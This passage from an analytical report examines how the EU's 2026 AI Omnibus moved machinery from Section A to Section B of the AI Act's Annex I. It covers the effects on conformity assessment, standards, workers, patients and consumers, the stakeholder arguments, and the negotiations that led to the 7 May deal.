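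The notified body checks the machine against the health and safety requirements in Annex III of the Machinery Regulation. The Commission must add requirements for high-risk AI to that annex, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. Once they apply, notified bodies will check machines against them in the same way as they check the rules on guards or emergency stops. Until then, they will use the existing safety requirements, which cover some aspects of self-evolving behaviour.

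The change would spare machine builders the risk of waiting for a notified body with an AI Act designation. It would also weaken the check. Machinery law requires a notified body to be competent for the products it assesses, but it has no equivalent of the AI Act's technology codes, so an authority wouldn't have to confirm that the body understands a particular kind of AI.

The notified body may also have less access to the AI. The July 2026 regulation requires the Commission to reflect Articles 8 to 15, 17, 19, 72 and 73 of the AI Act in machinery law, but not Article 43 or Annex VII. The Commission therefore does not have to carry over the notified body's right to see training data and the trained model, or the rule that a system trained on unsuitable data needs retraining. The Machinery Regulation does require the technical file to describe, where appropriate, the data and testing behind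 machines whose safety depends on sensors. A notified body can ask for more evidence, but a manufacturer's description is a weaker basis for judgement than the data themselves.

DIGITALEUROPE argued that moving to Section B would give manufacturers better standards and let them assess more products themselves. Better standards are plausible, because committees that know a product can adapt general AI standards to it. But self-assessment would still depend on standards. Machines in Part B of the Machinery Regulation's Annex I qualify for it only if standards cover all the relevant safety requirements, which will soon include the AI requirements. For an interim period, manufacturers can use the AI Act's standards to cover the AI requirements, so machine builders are also waiting for the JTC 21 drafts of those standards.

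For medical devices, the change is still a proposal. RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the committee largely kept the Commission's plan for reforming the two laws. If the MDR moved to Section B, its notified bodies would no longer need an AI Act designation to assess these products. This may discourage some from applying now, which would worsen the shortage if the proposal failed.

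### Two products on both tracks

The comparison covers two products, a forklift and the tumour program. The forklift's braking system keeps learning in the warehouse, so its AI is high-risk and machinery law requires a check by a notified body.

| Product and track | Who assesses it | Against which text | With which standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forklift, Section A (law before July 2026) | A machinery notified body with proven AI competence | Machinery Regulation and Articles 8 to 15 of the AI Act | Machinery standards and JTC 21's AI standards |
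| Forklift, Section B (law now) | A machinery notified body, with no AI Act designation | Machinery Regulation, including the AI requirements due by August 2028 | Machinery standards, with JTC 21's AI standards until machinery has its own |
| Tumour program, Section A (law now) | An MDR notified body with proven AI competence, which must also seek AI Act designation | MDR and Articles 8 to 15 and 17 of the AI Act | Medical device standards, EN 18286 and further AI standards once the Commission cites them |
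| Tumour program, Section B (proposed) | An MDR notified body, with no AI Act designation | MDR, including any AI requirements the Commission adds | Medical device standards and any AI standards adapted to devices |

A notified body checks both products on either track, so their assessments would remain independent after the move. Both manufacturers may also prove compliance without harmonised standards, but they must then convince the notified body with their own evidence. For this reason, Team-NB expects the delay in standards to make assessments more complex.

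If the forklift's model did not change after sale and therefore did not count as high-risk, the manufacturer could do its own assessment of the truck on either track, without an AI standard or a notified body that understands AI.

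## Would people lose protection?

Whether people would lose protection depends on the kind of harm and on how quickly the Commission acts. Safety law already requires manufacturers to prevent injuries, whatever causes them, but it contains few rules on training data, discrimination or finding out why an AI system failed. After a move to Section B, those protections would exist only once the Commission had written them into sectoral law. Aviation and vehicle law, in Section B from the start, offer the best evidence of how long that takes.

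### The objection of three governments

In *Simplification Without Deregulation*, Denmark, Slovenia and Spain opposed both the move to Section B and a broad lex specialis clause like Germany's. The document is a non-paper, an informal text in which governments set out a negotiating position. The three governments probably wrote it during the trilogue in spring 2026, because they asked the Council Presidency to stand by the Council's mandate.

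They argued that the two sections use different kinds of supervision. In aviation, a public authority must authorise a design before the manufacturer may sell it. A machine builder takes legal responsibility for its own product, and at most a notified body checks it before sale.

This difference matters when the law has a gap. If a new aircraft uses AI that no rule covers, the aviation authority can set special conditions before it approves the design, but a notified body can only check a machine against existing law. If machinery law has no rule on training data, the notified body can refuse a certificate because of poor data only if it can link the data to a breach of a safety requirement.

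DIGITALEUROPE replies that critics exaggerate the contrast, since both systems use compulsory checks before sale, independent certification and technical standards. This is partly right, because AI in a machine generally counts as high-risk only if the machine faces a third-party check or has to follow standards instead, so the move doesn't affect the many machines without such scrutiny. But DIGITALEUROPE doesn't address the point about gaps, because a notified body still can't add its own requirements.

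The non-paper also lists duties that would "simply cease to apply" after a transfer:

- quality management
- the duties of importers and authorised representatives
- registration in the EU database
- transparency
- incident reporting
- monitoring after sale

Some of these losses are smaller than they look. The Machinery Regulation also requires importers to make sure that the manufacturer has carried out the conformity assessment, so they would lose only the duty to check for compliance with the AI Act as well. For importers and representatives, the non-paper cites Article 18 of the AI Act, but that article is about keeping documents for ten years. The mistake doesn't affect the argument, because the correct articles, 22 for authorised representatives and 23 for importers, would also stop applying.

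Registration is a weaker example, because an ordinary machine has no such duty to lose.

If lawmakers had moved machinery on the same terms as the older Section B laws, people would have lost protections in quality management (Article 17), monitoring (Article 72) and incident reporting (Article 73), because nobody would have had to replace those articles. Lawmakers later added all three to the list of provisions that must be replaced for machinery.

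The three governments also feared that separate rules for each sector would require separate standards, causing new delays when late standards were already one of the reasons for the omnibus. EN 18286, the quality management standard that was still a draft when they wrote, lets providers in any sector show compliance in the same way. DIGITALEUROPE expects sector-specific standards to be better than general ones. Both could be right, since better standards for machines might still take years to write.

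They objected to the lex specialis clause because two laws can share an objective and still require very different things. They expected that, without a clear test for equivalence, authorities in different countries would disagree and companies would look for the easiest route. Spain had already asked for such a test in February, as a condition for supporting Germany's clause.

As alternatives, they proposed narrow amendments where duplication had been demonstrated, a single application and assessment under both laws, standards that connect the AI Act with sectoral law, and joint guidelines. The July 2026 regulation contains a version of each.

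### Machinery law and Article 17

The non-paper ends with a table comparing the Machinery Regulation with Article 17 of the AI Act, which covers quality management. The shortened version below includes a check against both laws.

| Subject | Machinery Regulation, according to the non-paper | AI Act, according to the non-paper | Is this correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who needs a quality system | Makers of series products and users of the Annex IX procedure | All providers of high-risk AI | Partly. Only Annex IX requires a full system |
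| Plan for complying with the law | Implicit | Explicit | Partly. Under Annex IX, the system must describe how the product will meet the requirements |
| Risk management | A general principle, outside the quality system | Part of the quality system | Partly. It is outside the system, but it is a binding duty |
| Data management | Not specified | Covers the whole life of the data | Yes |
| Monitoring after sale | A register of complaints | The quality system includes it | Mostly. Manufacturers must also test samples where the risk warrants it |
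| Incidents | Immediate corrective action | Reports of serious incidents | Partly. Manufacturers must also tell authorities about dangerous machines that break the rules |
| Development | Only manufacturing | Development and quality control | No. Annex IX also covers design |
| Responsibility of management | Structure and powers of management | A framework for accountability | Yes, and the two are similar |
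| Allowance for small firms | Only in how notified bodies work | In the provider's own duties | Yes, and here the AI Act is more lenient |

Several of these entries make machinery law look weaker than it is, but the entry on who needs a quality system makes it look stronger. Manufacturers of series products must have procedures to keep later units compliant, which is much less than a full quality system.

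The most important gap is in data management. A forklift manufacturer whose quality system has been approved by a notified body under Annex IX needs procedures for designing and testing the brakes. But if the truck uses AI to recognise people, Annex IX, unlike Article 17, doesn't specifically require a procedure for collecting and labelling the training images, or for correcting the data when engineers notice that few images show people crouching.

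The rules on reporting incidents also differ. Under machinery law, the manufacturer of a forklift that uses AI has to inform authorities if it has reason to believe that the forklift breaks the rules and endangers people. Under Article 73 of the AI Act, the manufacturer has to report a serious accident once it finds that the AI caused or probably caused the accident, even if the forklift meets every requirement. Authorities could then learn about a weakness that the requirements did not address.

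The non-paper is less convincing as a criticism of what Germany proposed. The three governments say the proposal treated Annex IX as equivalent to Article 17, but Germany's February draft did so only in part. Of the serious gaps in the table, the draft would have left open only the one in data management.

The three governments also promise to compare the rules on attacks and human oversight, but their table covers only quality management. Machinery law has some rules on both attacks and oversight, including protection of safety functions against tampering.

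### Eleven of twelve laws

The best-known figure in this dispute is that 11 of the 12 Section A laws contain no requirements specific to AI, according to TÜV AI.Lab's background paper *Analyse zu KI-Anforderungen in der EU-Gesetzgebung und Auswirkungen eines Sektor-Exits* (March 2026).

TÜV AI.Lab read each law and noted whether it mentions AI, systems that develop themselves, autonomous systems or anything similar. It then judged how far the law deals with risks specific to AI, such as biased training data, unexplained outputs and users who trust the system too much. The lab did not test products, interview notified bodies or examine how they already assess AI.

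TÜV AI.Lab found that the MDR and IVDR contain general rules on software design, risk management and performance, but none on AI. The laws on lifts, pressure equipment, cableways and gas appliances mention neither AI nor software. Without the AI Act, a lift with AI-controlled doors would still have to be safe, but its manufacturer would have no specific duty to examine the training data.

Toys are the clearest reason for concern. The new Toy Safety Regulation, which replaces the old directive on 1 August 2030, refers in its recitals to the AI Act for toys that contain AI. Lawmakers therefore apparently left AI rules out of toy law because they expected the AI Act to apply directly. The Annex I merger would have moved toys to Section B and removed the AI Act rules that toy law relies on, but toys have stayed in Section A.

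Machinery law is the exception among the 12. For machines with self-evolving behaviour that can operate with some autonomy, it requires manufacturers to:

- consider the risks that arise from this behaviour
- design the machine so that people can interact with it safely
- keep the control system within defined limits
- record safety decisions and make it possible to correct the machine
- prevent uncontrolled changes to settings and rules while the machine learns

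It also has some safety rules for autonomous mobile machines. TÜV AI.Lab objects that these rules miss AI that no longer learns after training and AI in stationary machines, which it says matter most in practice.

That objection is correct if "self-evolving" covers only systems that keep learning, but the meaning of the term is disputed. Under TÜV AI.Lab's narrow reading, the AI Act wouldn't protect people much either, because a machine's AI usually wouldn't be high-risk if its model is fixed. The main exceptions are products on the Part B list, such as devices that detect people near a machine.

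The figure of 11 out of 12 is good evidence that most sectoral laws don't regulate AI as such, but weaker evidence of how well they protect people. If a diagnostic program misses tumours, the MDR applies whether the cause is a coding error or poor training data. TÜV AI.Lab therefore goes too far in concluding that AI in these sectors would be "not regulated at all" after a move. Its own descriptions of the general safety rules contradict that conclusion.

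TÜV AI.Lab had already considered the possibility that the Commission would add AI rules later. It noted that Parliament's text set out an aim without obliging anyone to write such rules or specifying what they should contain. DIGITALEUROPE's reply that the Commission would add them therefore doesn't settle the matter. DIGITALEUROPE itself says the text "empowers" the Commission, which is weaker than requiring it to act.

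### Who benefits from which rules?

Five testing companies, including TÜV SÜD and TÜV Rheinland, founded TÜV AI.Lab as a joint venture in 2023. These companies would earn money from checks under the AI Act. Two weeks before the paper appeared, TÜV AI.Lab, the TÜV association and the testing company DEKRA signed an open letter against the move, *Offener Brief* (2026). The other six signatories included AlgorithmWatch, which investigates the effects of automated decisions on people, and the Open Knowledge Foundation. The letter makes the same claim that most product laws have no AI requirements.

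Their interest doesn't make the finding wrong. Anyone can check it by searching the 12 laws for rules on AI, and DIGITALEUROPE doesn't dispute it. The interest matters more for TÜV AI.Lab's forecasts and its claim that the AI Act is not a burden, because those are harder to check.

DIGITALEUROPE argues that the certification industry is defending "a stream of mandatory third-party assessments", and that more work for certifiers does not make products safer. But manufacturers also have money at stake. In *Industrielle KI im KI-Omnibus* (2026), ZVEI, the association of Germany's electrical and digital industry, cites a Commission estimate that a company able to build on existing systems would pay an additional €23,850 to €40,400 per high-risk product. ZVEI thinks the true cost is higher.

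If the move only transferred the same duties to another law, manufacturers would save just the part of this cost that comes from overlaps. But DIGITALEUROPE expects costs to "drop dramatically", partly because manufacturers could assess more products themselves. It also says it doesn't want to eliminate any conformity assessment. These claims are compatible only in the narrow sense that the assessments would remain, but manufacturers would carry out more of them alone. Users of those products would lose an independent check, even if every written requirement stayed the same.

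### What workers might lose

The German Trade Union Confederation (DGB) focused on workplaces where people and machines work side by side, such as a production line where a robot arm hands parts to a worker. DIGITALEUROPE replied that machinery law exists to protect workers and already deals with safety in automated environments. Machinery law does cover the danger of the arm hitting someone, but Article 14 of the AI Act has more detailed rules on the worker's ability to understand and overrule the AI.

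Ståhl and Romani, of the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), are more specific about what workers could lose. In their story, a forklift fails to brake for the driver's colleague. The driver gets no warning, and the safety representative has no record from which to find the cause. Ståhl and Romani want workers to be able to rely on proper testing, reliable performance in real conditions, a way to investigate failures, and human oversight.

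If the forklift's AI counts as self-evolving, machinery law already provides part of this. From January 2027, such a system must record data on its safety decisions. The record might show whether the camera delivered a picture and whether the software recognised a person in it. It would not show that the training images contained too few people stepping out from behind boxes. To find that out, an investigator would need the training data documentation required by the AI Act. If the AI is not self-evolving, this recording duty doesn't apply, but the AI Act's logging duty usually wouldn't have applied either.

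Ståhl and Romani also complain that workers' protection is uncertain until the new machinery rules apply. But the AI Act's duties for products would not have applied before August 2028 either, so workers would lose protection only if the new rules took effect later than that or were weaker.

Standards can't replace a legal duty that sectoral law leaves out. During the transition, a machine builder may use the AI Act's standards to show compliance, but a standard only explains how to meet a legal requirement. If the Commission left the duty to report serious incidents out of machinery law, a standard that describes good reporting would not oblige anyone to report.

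### Consumers, patients and discrimination

BEUC, the European consumer organisation, similarly criticised the deal that negotiators reached in May 2026. It feared that machines would escape AI supervision and that people could get hurt when the machines failed, according to *EU-Parlament und Rat einigen sich auf gelockerte Pflichten für die Industrie* (Köver, 2026). Machinery law also covers consumer products, such as robot lawnmowers. A mower that uses AI to stop its blades when a child comes near clearly has a safety function. But like a forklift, it would normally be high-risk only if its behaviour counted as self-evolving, so the AI Act's high-risk duties would not have applied to many such mowers anyway.

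BEUC also objected that the deal would let the Commission later remove more AI from the AI Act without a new law. It was probably referring to the Commission's power under Article 2(13) to limit AI Act duties where sectoral law gives equal protection. Under the final text in the Official Journal, Parliament or the Council can block such a decision within three months. These limits make the power narrower than a general power to remove AI from the Act, although the Commission itself judges whether protection is equal.

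DIGITALEUROPE tells consumer groups, and the doctors and hospitals with similar concerns about medical AI, that all obligations remain "in full". That would be true only if the Commission copied them in full, which Parliament's proposal did not guarantee.

The strongest objection concerns harms other than injuries. In Amnesty International's *Open Letter*, about 40 organisations warned that Parliament's changes to Annex I would undermine the basic protection of fundamental rights for high-risk medical AI. They also criticised the Commission for proposing the omnibus without an impact assessment. As a result, lawmakers had no official estimate of how much protection people might lose.

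A product can be safe and still treat people unequally. Suppose doctors working alone find 80 out of 100 skin cancers, regardless of the patient's skin color. With an AI program, they find 95 out of 100 on light skin but only 85 on dark skin. Detection improves for both groups, so the program could well pass the MDR's test of benefit against risk. Yet patients with dark skin benefit much less, perhaps only because the training data contained few pictures of them.

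The MDR requires the manufacturer to reduce risks as far as possible, so a notified body might still ask about the difference. But the AI Act addresses it directly, through its rules on fundamental rights and biased data. EU law would still prohibit racial discrimination in health care after a move to Section B. To rely on that law, though, a patient would first have to discover the unequal results, whereas the AI Act requires the manufacturer to look for them before sale.

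A move would also affect the authorities that protect fundamental rights. Under Article 77 of the AI Act, an equality body can obtain documentation about a high-risk AI system through the market surveillance authority. Article 77 doesn't apply to Section B products, so after a move the equality body would need to rely on whatever powers it has under other laws.

Discrimination is a smaller concern for most machines than for medical devices. If a camera fails to recognise people with dark skin, the machine may injure them, so safety law applies. Privacy is a more likely problem. A forklift that uses cameras to detect people also films workers all day, and an employer might use the footage to monitor them. Data protection law covers this in either section of Annex I, but the manufacturer's duty to consider privacy during design comes from Article 9 of the AI Act.

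Sectoral law can include rights such as non-discrimination. The EU's aviation safety agency has included fairness and non-discrimination in its plans for AI, although aviation law is mainly about preventing accidents. It is unclear whether the Commission would add similar protections to each product law, or how soon.

### Where does the forecast of 5 to 10 years come from?

TÜV AI.Lab predicted a move to Section B would leave a regulatory gap of 5 to 10 years, and called this the best case. It assumed lawmakers would start writing AI rules into the sectoral laws immediately after the omnibus and finish in 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. Companies would then have to comply from the early or mid-2030s, and new standards might take longer.

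These dates don't quite support the forecast of a 5-to-10-year gap. The AI Act's duties for products start in August 2028. If the sectoral rules applied from the early or mid-2030s, the gap would last roughly two to seven years. It reaches 5 to 10 years only if counted from around 2026, when manufacturers had no such duties under either approach. In its summary, TÜV AI.Lab refers more cautiously to "some years".

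DIGITALEUROPE points out that TÜV AI.Lab seems to have assumed a full legislative procedure for each law, not the faster delegated acts that Parliament wanted. DIGITALEUROPE considers any delay beyond the omnibus "negligible". ZVEI claims that the Section B approach already works for vehicles and aviation.

ZVEI made this claim in April 2026, when the approach had hardly begun. Articles 102 to 109 of the AI Act, which require the Commission to take the AI requirements into account in Section B laws, have applied only since 27 July 2026. Aviation and vehicle law had been in Section B since 2024, but until that date the Commission could prepare new rules without having to follow the AI Act. The record so far therefore shows how quickly two sectors prepared voluntarily, not how well the legal duty works.

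### Aviation

Aviation has made the most visible progress. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September 2026, EASA (2026), the EU's aviation safety agency, describes the steps so far:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | Second version of its plan for AI in aviation |
| March 2024 | Guidance on AI that assists people or works with them |
| November 2025 | First formal proposal for AI rules, in response to the AI Act's requirements |
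| June 2026 | Draft of the next version of the guidance |

The framework covers much of the same ground as the AI Act. An applicant would have to show that its training data are suitable and representative, explain the system's limits, and give people a workable way to override it. EASA also stresses that a person "in the loop" needs training and realistic tasks. In some respects, the framework suits the sector better than the AI Act does. For example, the required evidence depends on how much people rely on the AI, so a tool whose output someone else checks independently may not need its own approval.

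But EASA's November 2025 proposal is still not law. It contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, which are technical rules that EASA adopts itself and are less binding than a Commission regulation. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the first one's general framework to the different areas of aviation. EASA was still working on that step in September 2026, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*.

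EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, published its first proposal for AI rules 15 months after the AI Act entered into force, and ten months later still listed it as a proposal. EASA had worked on AI since before the Act existed, and no comparable agency writes the rules for machines, lifts or toys. But EASA had no deadline, and it had to develop methods for systems as different as drones and tools for air traffic controllers. Copying the AI Act's requirements into a law on machines should be easier.

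### Cars

The record for cars is weaker. On 3 March 2026, the European Commission changed its rules for approving fully automated vehicles. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) prepares the way for unlimited sales of cars that park themselves, which had been limited to 1,500 registrations per type per year. Manufacturers must meet additional technical requirements and test the system in selected scenarios.

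The Commission had an obvious opportunity to consider the AI Act when it adopted the March regulation, because it used its power under Article 11(2) of the regulation on vehicle safety. Article 109 of the AI Act, as reproduced in *CHAPTER XIII*, law firm Hannes Snellman's edition of the Act's final provisions, requires the Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when it uses this power. But the March regulation doesn't mention the AI Act in its recitals or articles. The Commission did not break the law, because Article 109 started to apply almost five months later. One regulation is also too little evidence to predict what the Commission will do in future.

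International rules support the same conclusion. On 24 June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first global regulation for fully driverless systems. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) explains that manufacturers must have a safety management system and present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes common requirements and a shared method for testing whether vehicles meet them.

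A separate UN group on AI in vehicles has made less progress. In spring 2026, it was still drafting a reference document on the risks, and some members wanted changes to the parts on bias and risk management, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules.

Car passengers and pedestrians still have protection in the meantime, because authorities approve automated vehicles before sale. Testing how a car behaves when a child runs into the road may protect the child better than checking documents about training data. DIGITALEUROPE is right that nobody would call these cars unregulated. But the AI Act's requirements on data, oversight and logging have not visibly shaped the rules for cars, so cars don't show that Section B leads to the same obligations under sectoral law.

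More than two years after the AI Act entered into force, aviation has a serious proposal and the March rules for automated cars do not appear to include the Act's requirements, so neither sector supports the claim that the delay would be negligible. A gap of several years would therefore have been plausible under Parliament's merger, which covered 12 laws and set no deadline for any of them. A 10-year gap would require much slower work than EASA's. For machinery, the Commission has about two years to meet a fixed deadline, which is less time than aviation has already taken.

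## What became of the proposal for machinery?

Machinery law moved to Section B on 27 July 2026, while the other 11 laws stayed in Section A. The transfer came with conditions that none of the older Section B laws have. The Commission must write AI requirements into the Machinery Regulation. These requirements must reflect a fixed list of AI Act articles and apply by 2 August 2028.

### How the talks broke down

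Parliament and the Council agreed early to postpone the high-risk duties, the main purpose of the omnibus. The Council settled its position on 13 March 2026, and Parliament adopted its own on 26 March by 569 votes to 45. Parliament's vote covered the whole package, so it doesn't show how many members supported the Annex I merger. By the talks on 28 April, according to the legal publisher Conventus Law, the institutions had also agreed on the new dates. They still disagreed about AI in products because the Council had broadly followed the Commission's proposal and did not want the merger.

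Cyprus, which held the Council Presidency, looked for a compromise. The Austrian Parliament's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a register entry for the Presidency's revised negotiating mandate, is dated 17 April. That was two days before Merz's speech in Hanover, so the speech can't have prompted the mandate. Table.Media's *Industrial AI* (2026) reported that the mandate set out four graduated options for compromising with Parliament.

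VDMA's comments on a Presidency proposal from the talks give some idea of what Cyprus had in mind, although the five elements they cover may not match the four options exactly:

- a mechanism to limit the AI Act where sectoral law has similar AI requirements
- a deadline for the Commission's guidelines on combining procedures under both laws
- a narrower definition of "safety component"
- a clarification that risk management need not cover risks the AI system doesn't affect
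- a clarification that manufacturers keep their choice of conformity assessment

None of these would have moved a law to Section B. The Presidency offered them as an alternative to the transfer, but the AI Act now contains both the transfer and versions of at least four of them. They mainly benefit products that remain in Section A.

When the member states' ambassadors in Brussels discussed the mandate on 22 April, they gave Cyprus some flexibility, according to a Presidency note (Council of the EU, 2026). But Table.Media's *Industrial AI* (2026) reported a day later that they had rejected any weakening of the rules on industrial AI and were heading for open conflict with Parliament. The flexibility therefore probably concerned other disputed points in the note, such as the powers of the Commission's AI Office. The note also describes Parliament's demand as a transfer of "all or some sectoral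 laws", so negotiators apparently knew before the talks collapsed that a partial transfer was an option.

Ten governments reportedly objected in April to taking products out of the AI Act's direct scope: Austria, Denmark, Greece, Latvia, the Netherlands, Portugal, Romania, Slovakia, Slovenia and Spain. Agence Europe's *AI Omnibus European Commission confident of agreement* names six of them, plus Hungary, as opponents of the merger.

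The ten countries have about 29% of the EU's population, or 31% with Hungary. Blocking a law in the Council takes at least four countries with more than 35% of the population. The ten could make a deal difficult, but they needed at least one more large country to block it.

Germany's government was also divided. The Social Democrats (SPD), who govern with Chancellor Merz's Christian Democrats, wrote to German members of the European Parliament before the talks and urged them to oppose changes that would weaken the AI Act, contrary to the position Merz was promoting. CADE's *German coalition split emerges over proposed changes to EU AI rules*, which summarises a report by Euractiv, says the SPD lawmakers feared inconsistent rules and less protection, particularly for consumers.

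Negotiations on 28 April ended without agreement after 12 hours, according to The Next Web's *EU and Parliament fail to agree on AI Act changes* (2026). heise online's *Blockade in Brussels* reports that the main obstacle was a demand by the European People's Party, shared by Merz, to exclude most industrial AI, including AI in medical technology, from the AI Act. The Greens, the Social Democrats and several governments opposed this.

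Some of the anger arose because the dispute also held up the omnibus's ban on apps that create fake nude images of people. Sergey Lagodinsky, who negotiated for the Greens, accused Merz of taking the legislative process hostage, and the Dutch MEP Kim van Sparrentak called the blockade a "coup" by the German wing of the European People's Party. Both opposed the merger. The Council had also refused to move on industrial AI, so it contributed to the deadlock too.

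### The deal of 7 May

On 30 April, the day after the talks failed, Germany said for the first time what legal form it wanted. Markus Richter, state secretary at the digital ministry, recommended at an informal meeting of ministers in Cyprus that "industrial regulation be moved to the Annex" and that the rest stay in Section A (Agence Europe). All 12 laws were already in Annex I, so he must have meant Section B of that annex.

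Richter's proposal was narrower than the merger, clearer than Merz's promise to exempt industrial AI, and close to the final result. He didn't define "industrial regulation", but the term most obviously covers machinery and clearly doesn't cover toys.

Negotiators announced an agreement on 7 May, according to Table.Media's *AI Omnibus* (2026). The test in Article 6(1) still applies to machines, but the AI Act's duties no longer do. *AI Omnibus* is therefore inaccurate in saying that AI covered by the Machinery Regulation would no longer automatically count as high-risk.

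Parliament gave up the transfer of 11 of the 12 laws and its rule that the Commission must not go beyond the AI Act's requirements. The final text calls for a "consistent" level of protection, which would allow a stricter rule for machines on some points.

The Council agreed that the AI Act would not apply directly to machinery, although its ambassadors had defended direct application two weeks earlier. In return, the governments that feared a loss of protection got a binding list and a deadline. The Council also kept more control over the separate mechanism for products in Section A, because the final text requires delegated acts, which the Council can block, instead of the implementing acts that the Presidency had proposed. VDMA had recommended this change.

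The Council probably shifted in large part because the duties for sensitive uses were due to start on 2 August 2026. Both institutions wanted to postpone those duties and to ban fake nude images. For the Council, accepting a transfer limited to machinery was better than losing the whole package.

EU ambassadors approved the deal on 13 May (Agence Europe, *EU ambassadors approve provisional agreement on AI Omnibus package*, 2026). Parliament voted in June, and the Council gave its final approval on 29 June (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026).

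### What the Commission has to write

The transfer takes up very little of the new regulation. Lawmakers deleted point 1 of Section A and added the Machinery Regulation to Section B as point 21. The deleted point referred to the old Machinery Directive, which still governs machines sold before 20 January 2027, so strictly speaking neither section now covers those machines. This has no practical effect, because the AI Act's duties for products do not start until August 2028.

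The replacement rules are in Article 8 of the Machinery Regulation. Under the new paragraphs, the Commission "shall adopt" delegated acts that add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI to Annex III of that regulation. They cover both safety components and AI systems that are themselves machinery products. The new requirements must reflect the "relevant requirements" in these parts of the AI Act (Official Journal of the European Union):

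- Articles 8 to 15, on the AI system itself, including risk management, data, logging and human oversight
- Article 17, on quality management
- Article 19, on keeping logs
- Article 72, on monitoring after sale
- Article 73, on reporting serious incidents

This is much stronger than the wording for cars and aircraft, where the Commission only has to take Articles 8 to 15 into account. If the Commission left out incident reporting, for example, critics could point to the specific article it had failed to reflect. The Commission still has some discretion because of the word "relevant": it might conclude that a requirement makes little sense for machines, or that existing machinery law already covers it.

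The Commission also has to fit these duties into Annex III of the Machinery Regulation, which covers how manufacturers design and build machines. A logging requirement fits easily because the log is part of the machine. A duty to report an accident within 15 days fits less well because it concerns what the company does after the sale, which can't be checked by inspecting the machine.

VDMA had objected to the instruction to change the health and safety requirements, pointing out that the AI Act contains no such requirements, while the Machinery Regulation already does. The objection is partly about terminology, but the mismatch is real for Articles 17, 72 and 73.

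The mismatch could also lead to a legal dispute. Under the EU treaties, a delegated act may change only "non-essential elements" of a law, a limit that is repeated in recital 45 of the July 2026 regulation. A manufacturer might argue that an entirely new reporting duty is essential, and that only Parliament and the Council can create it. The Commission would have a good answer, because Parliament and the Council named Article 73 in the regulation and left only the details open.

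It is less clear how the Commission will treat fundamental rights. Article 9 of the AI Act requires providers to consider risks to privacy and equal treatment, but the Commission is allowed to add only "health and safety requirements" to machinery law. A rule that a forklift's cameras must recognise people in poor light is clearly about safety, but a rule limiting the footage they store is not. However, the Commission must also take account of the AI Act's objectives, which include fundamental rights. It could defend either including privacy or leaving it out, so this is one of the main things to look for in a draft.

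### Which standards count in the meantime?

Machine builders may use the AI Act's standards until standards for AI in machinery exist. Under the new Article 20(10) of the Machinery Regulation, high-risk AI that complies with the AI Act's standards, or with common specifications that the Commission adopts under that Act, is presumed to conform with the AI requirements in Annex III.

This rule lasts until the Commission has cited standards, or adopted common specifications, on AI under the Machinery Regulation, which could happen years after the delegated act arrives. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an analysis by a French organisation that follows occupational risks in Europe, instead presents the rule as a solution for the time before the delegated act. The rule is likely to matter most after August 2028, because a presumption of conformity has little use before there are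 AI requirements to conform to.

A forklift manufacturer could then follow EN 18286, the AI Act's quality management standard, to show that it meets the corresponding part of machinery law. If the Commission heavily rewrites the AI Act's requirements to suit machines, JTC 21's standards will fit less well, and manufacturers may need to fill the gaps with their own evidence.

### Duties that are not on the list

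The Commission's list omits several AI Act duties. Most of these omissions matter little because machinery law already contains similar duties, but two are significant.

| AI Act duty left off the list | Counterpart in the Machinery Regulation |
|---|---|
| Keep documents for ten years (Article 18) | Yes, for the same period |
| Correct, withdraw or recall unsafe products (Article 20) | Yes |
| Give authorities evidence on request (Article 21) | Yes |
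| Appoint a representative in the EU (Article 22) | Optional |
| Checks by importers and distributors (Articles 23 and 24) | Yes, for compliance with machinery law |
| Suppliers of AI components must share information (Article 25) | No specific duty |
| Duties of companies that use the AI (Article 26) | No |
| Registration in the EU database (Article 49) | No, but ordinary machines had no such duty to lose |

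The omission of Article 26 affects workers most. The article applies to deployers, meaning companies and authorities that use an AI system in their work. For a warehouse with AI-controlled forklifts, it would have required the employer to follow the manufacturer's instructions, assign trained people to oversee the system, monitor it and keep its logs. The employer would also have had to tell workers about the system before using it.

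The Commission can't easily put such duties into the Machinery Regulation, which mainly regulates companies that make and sell machines. Forklift drivers would still have some protection under workplace safety law, which requires employers to assess risks and train people on their equipment, but it has no general rule that employers must tell drivers when the brakes rely on AI.

The omission of Article 25 could hurt machine builders themselves. Many small manufacturers will buy a vision system instead of developing one. Article 25 of the AI Act requires the supplier of a component for a high-risk system to agree in writing to give the system's provider the information and technical access it needs. Under machinery law, the manufacturer will need to show what data the supplier used for training but may have to negotiate for that information alone, and a company that buys a few hundred cameras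 a year has little leverage over a large software firm.

The transfer also leaves some AI systems in machines under the AI Act, because Article 2(2) limits the Act only for high-risk AI. If a forklift has a voice assistant that answers maintenance questions, the ordinary transparency rules still apply to the assistant, though hardly any of the Act applies to the AI that brakes when someone is in the way. This follows from how Section B has worked for vehicles since 2024.

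### A machine builder's calendar

A company that plans to sell a forklift with a self-learning braking system has several dates to consider.

| Date | What changes |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | Machinery law moves to Section B |
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation replaces the Machinery Directive |
| 2 August 2027 | No change now, but the AI Act's duties for machines would have started here under the law before July 2026 |
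| 2 December 2027 | The AI Act's duties start for sensitive uses, including any recruitment software the company uses |
| 2 August 2028 | The new AI requirements in machinery law must apply |

Until January 2027, the forklift must meet the general safety rules of the Machinery Directive, which include nothing specific to AI. From then on, the Machinery Regulation requires a notified body to check the self-learning braking system, and the forklift must record its safety decisions. These rules apply whatever happens to the delegated act, so the company faces its first AI-related checks about 18 months before the new requirements are due.

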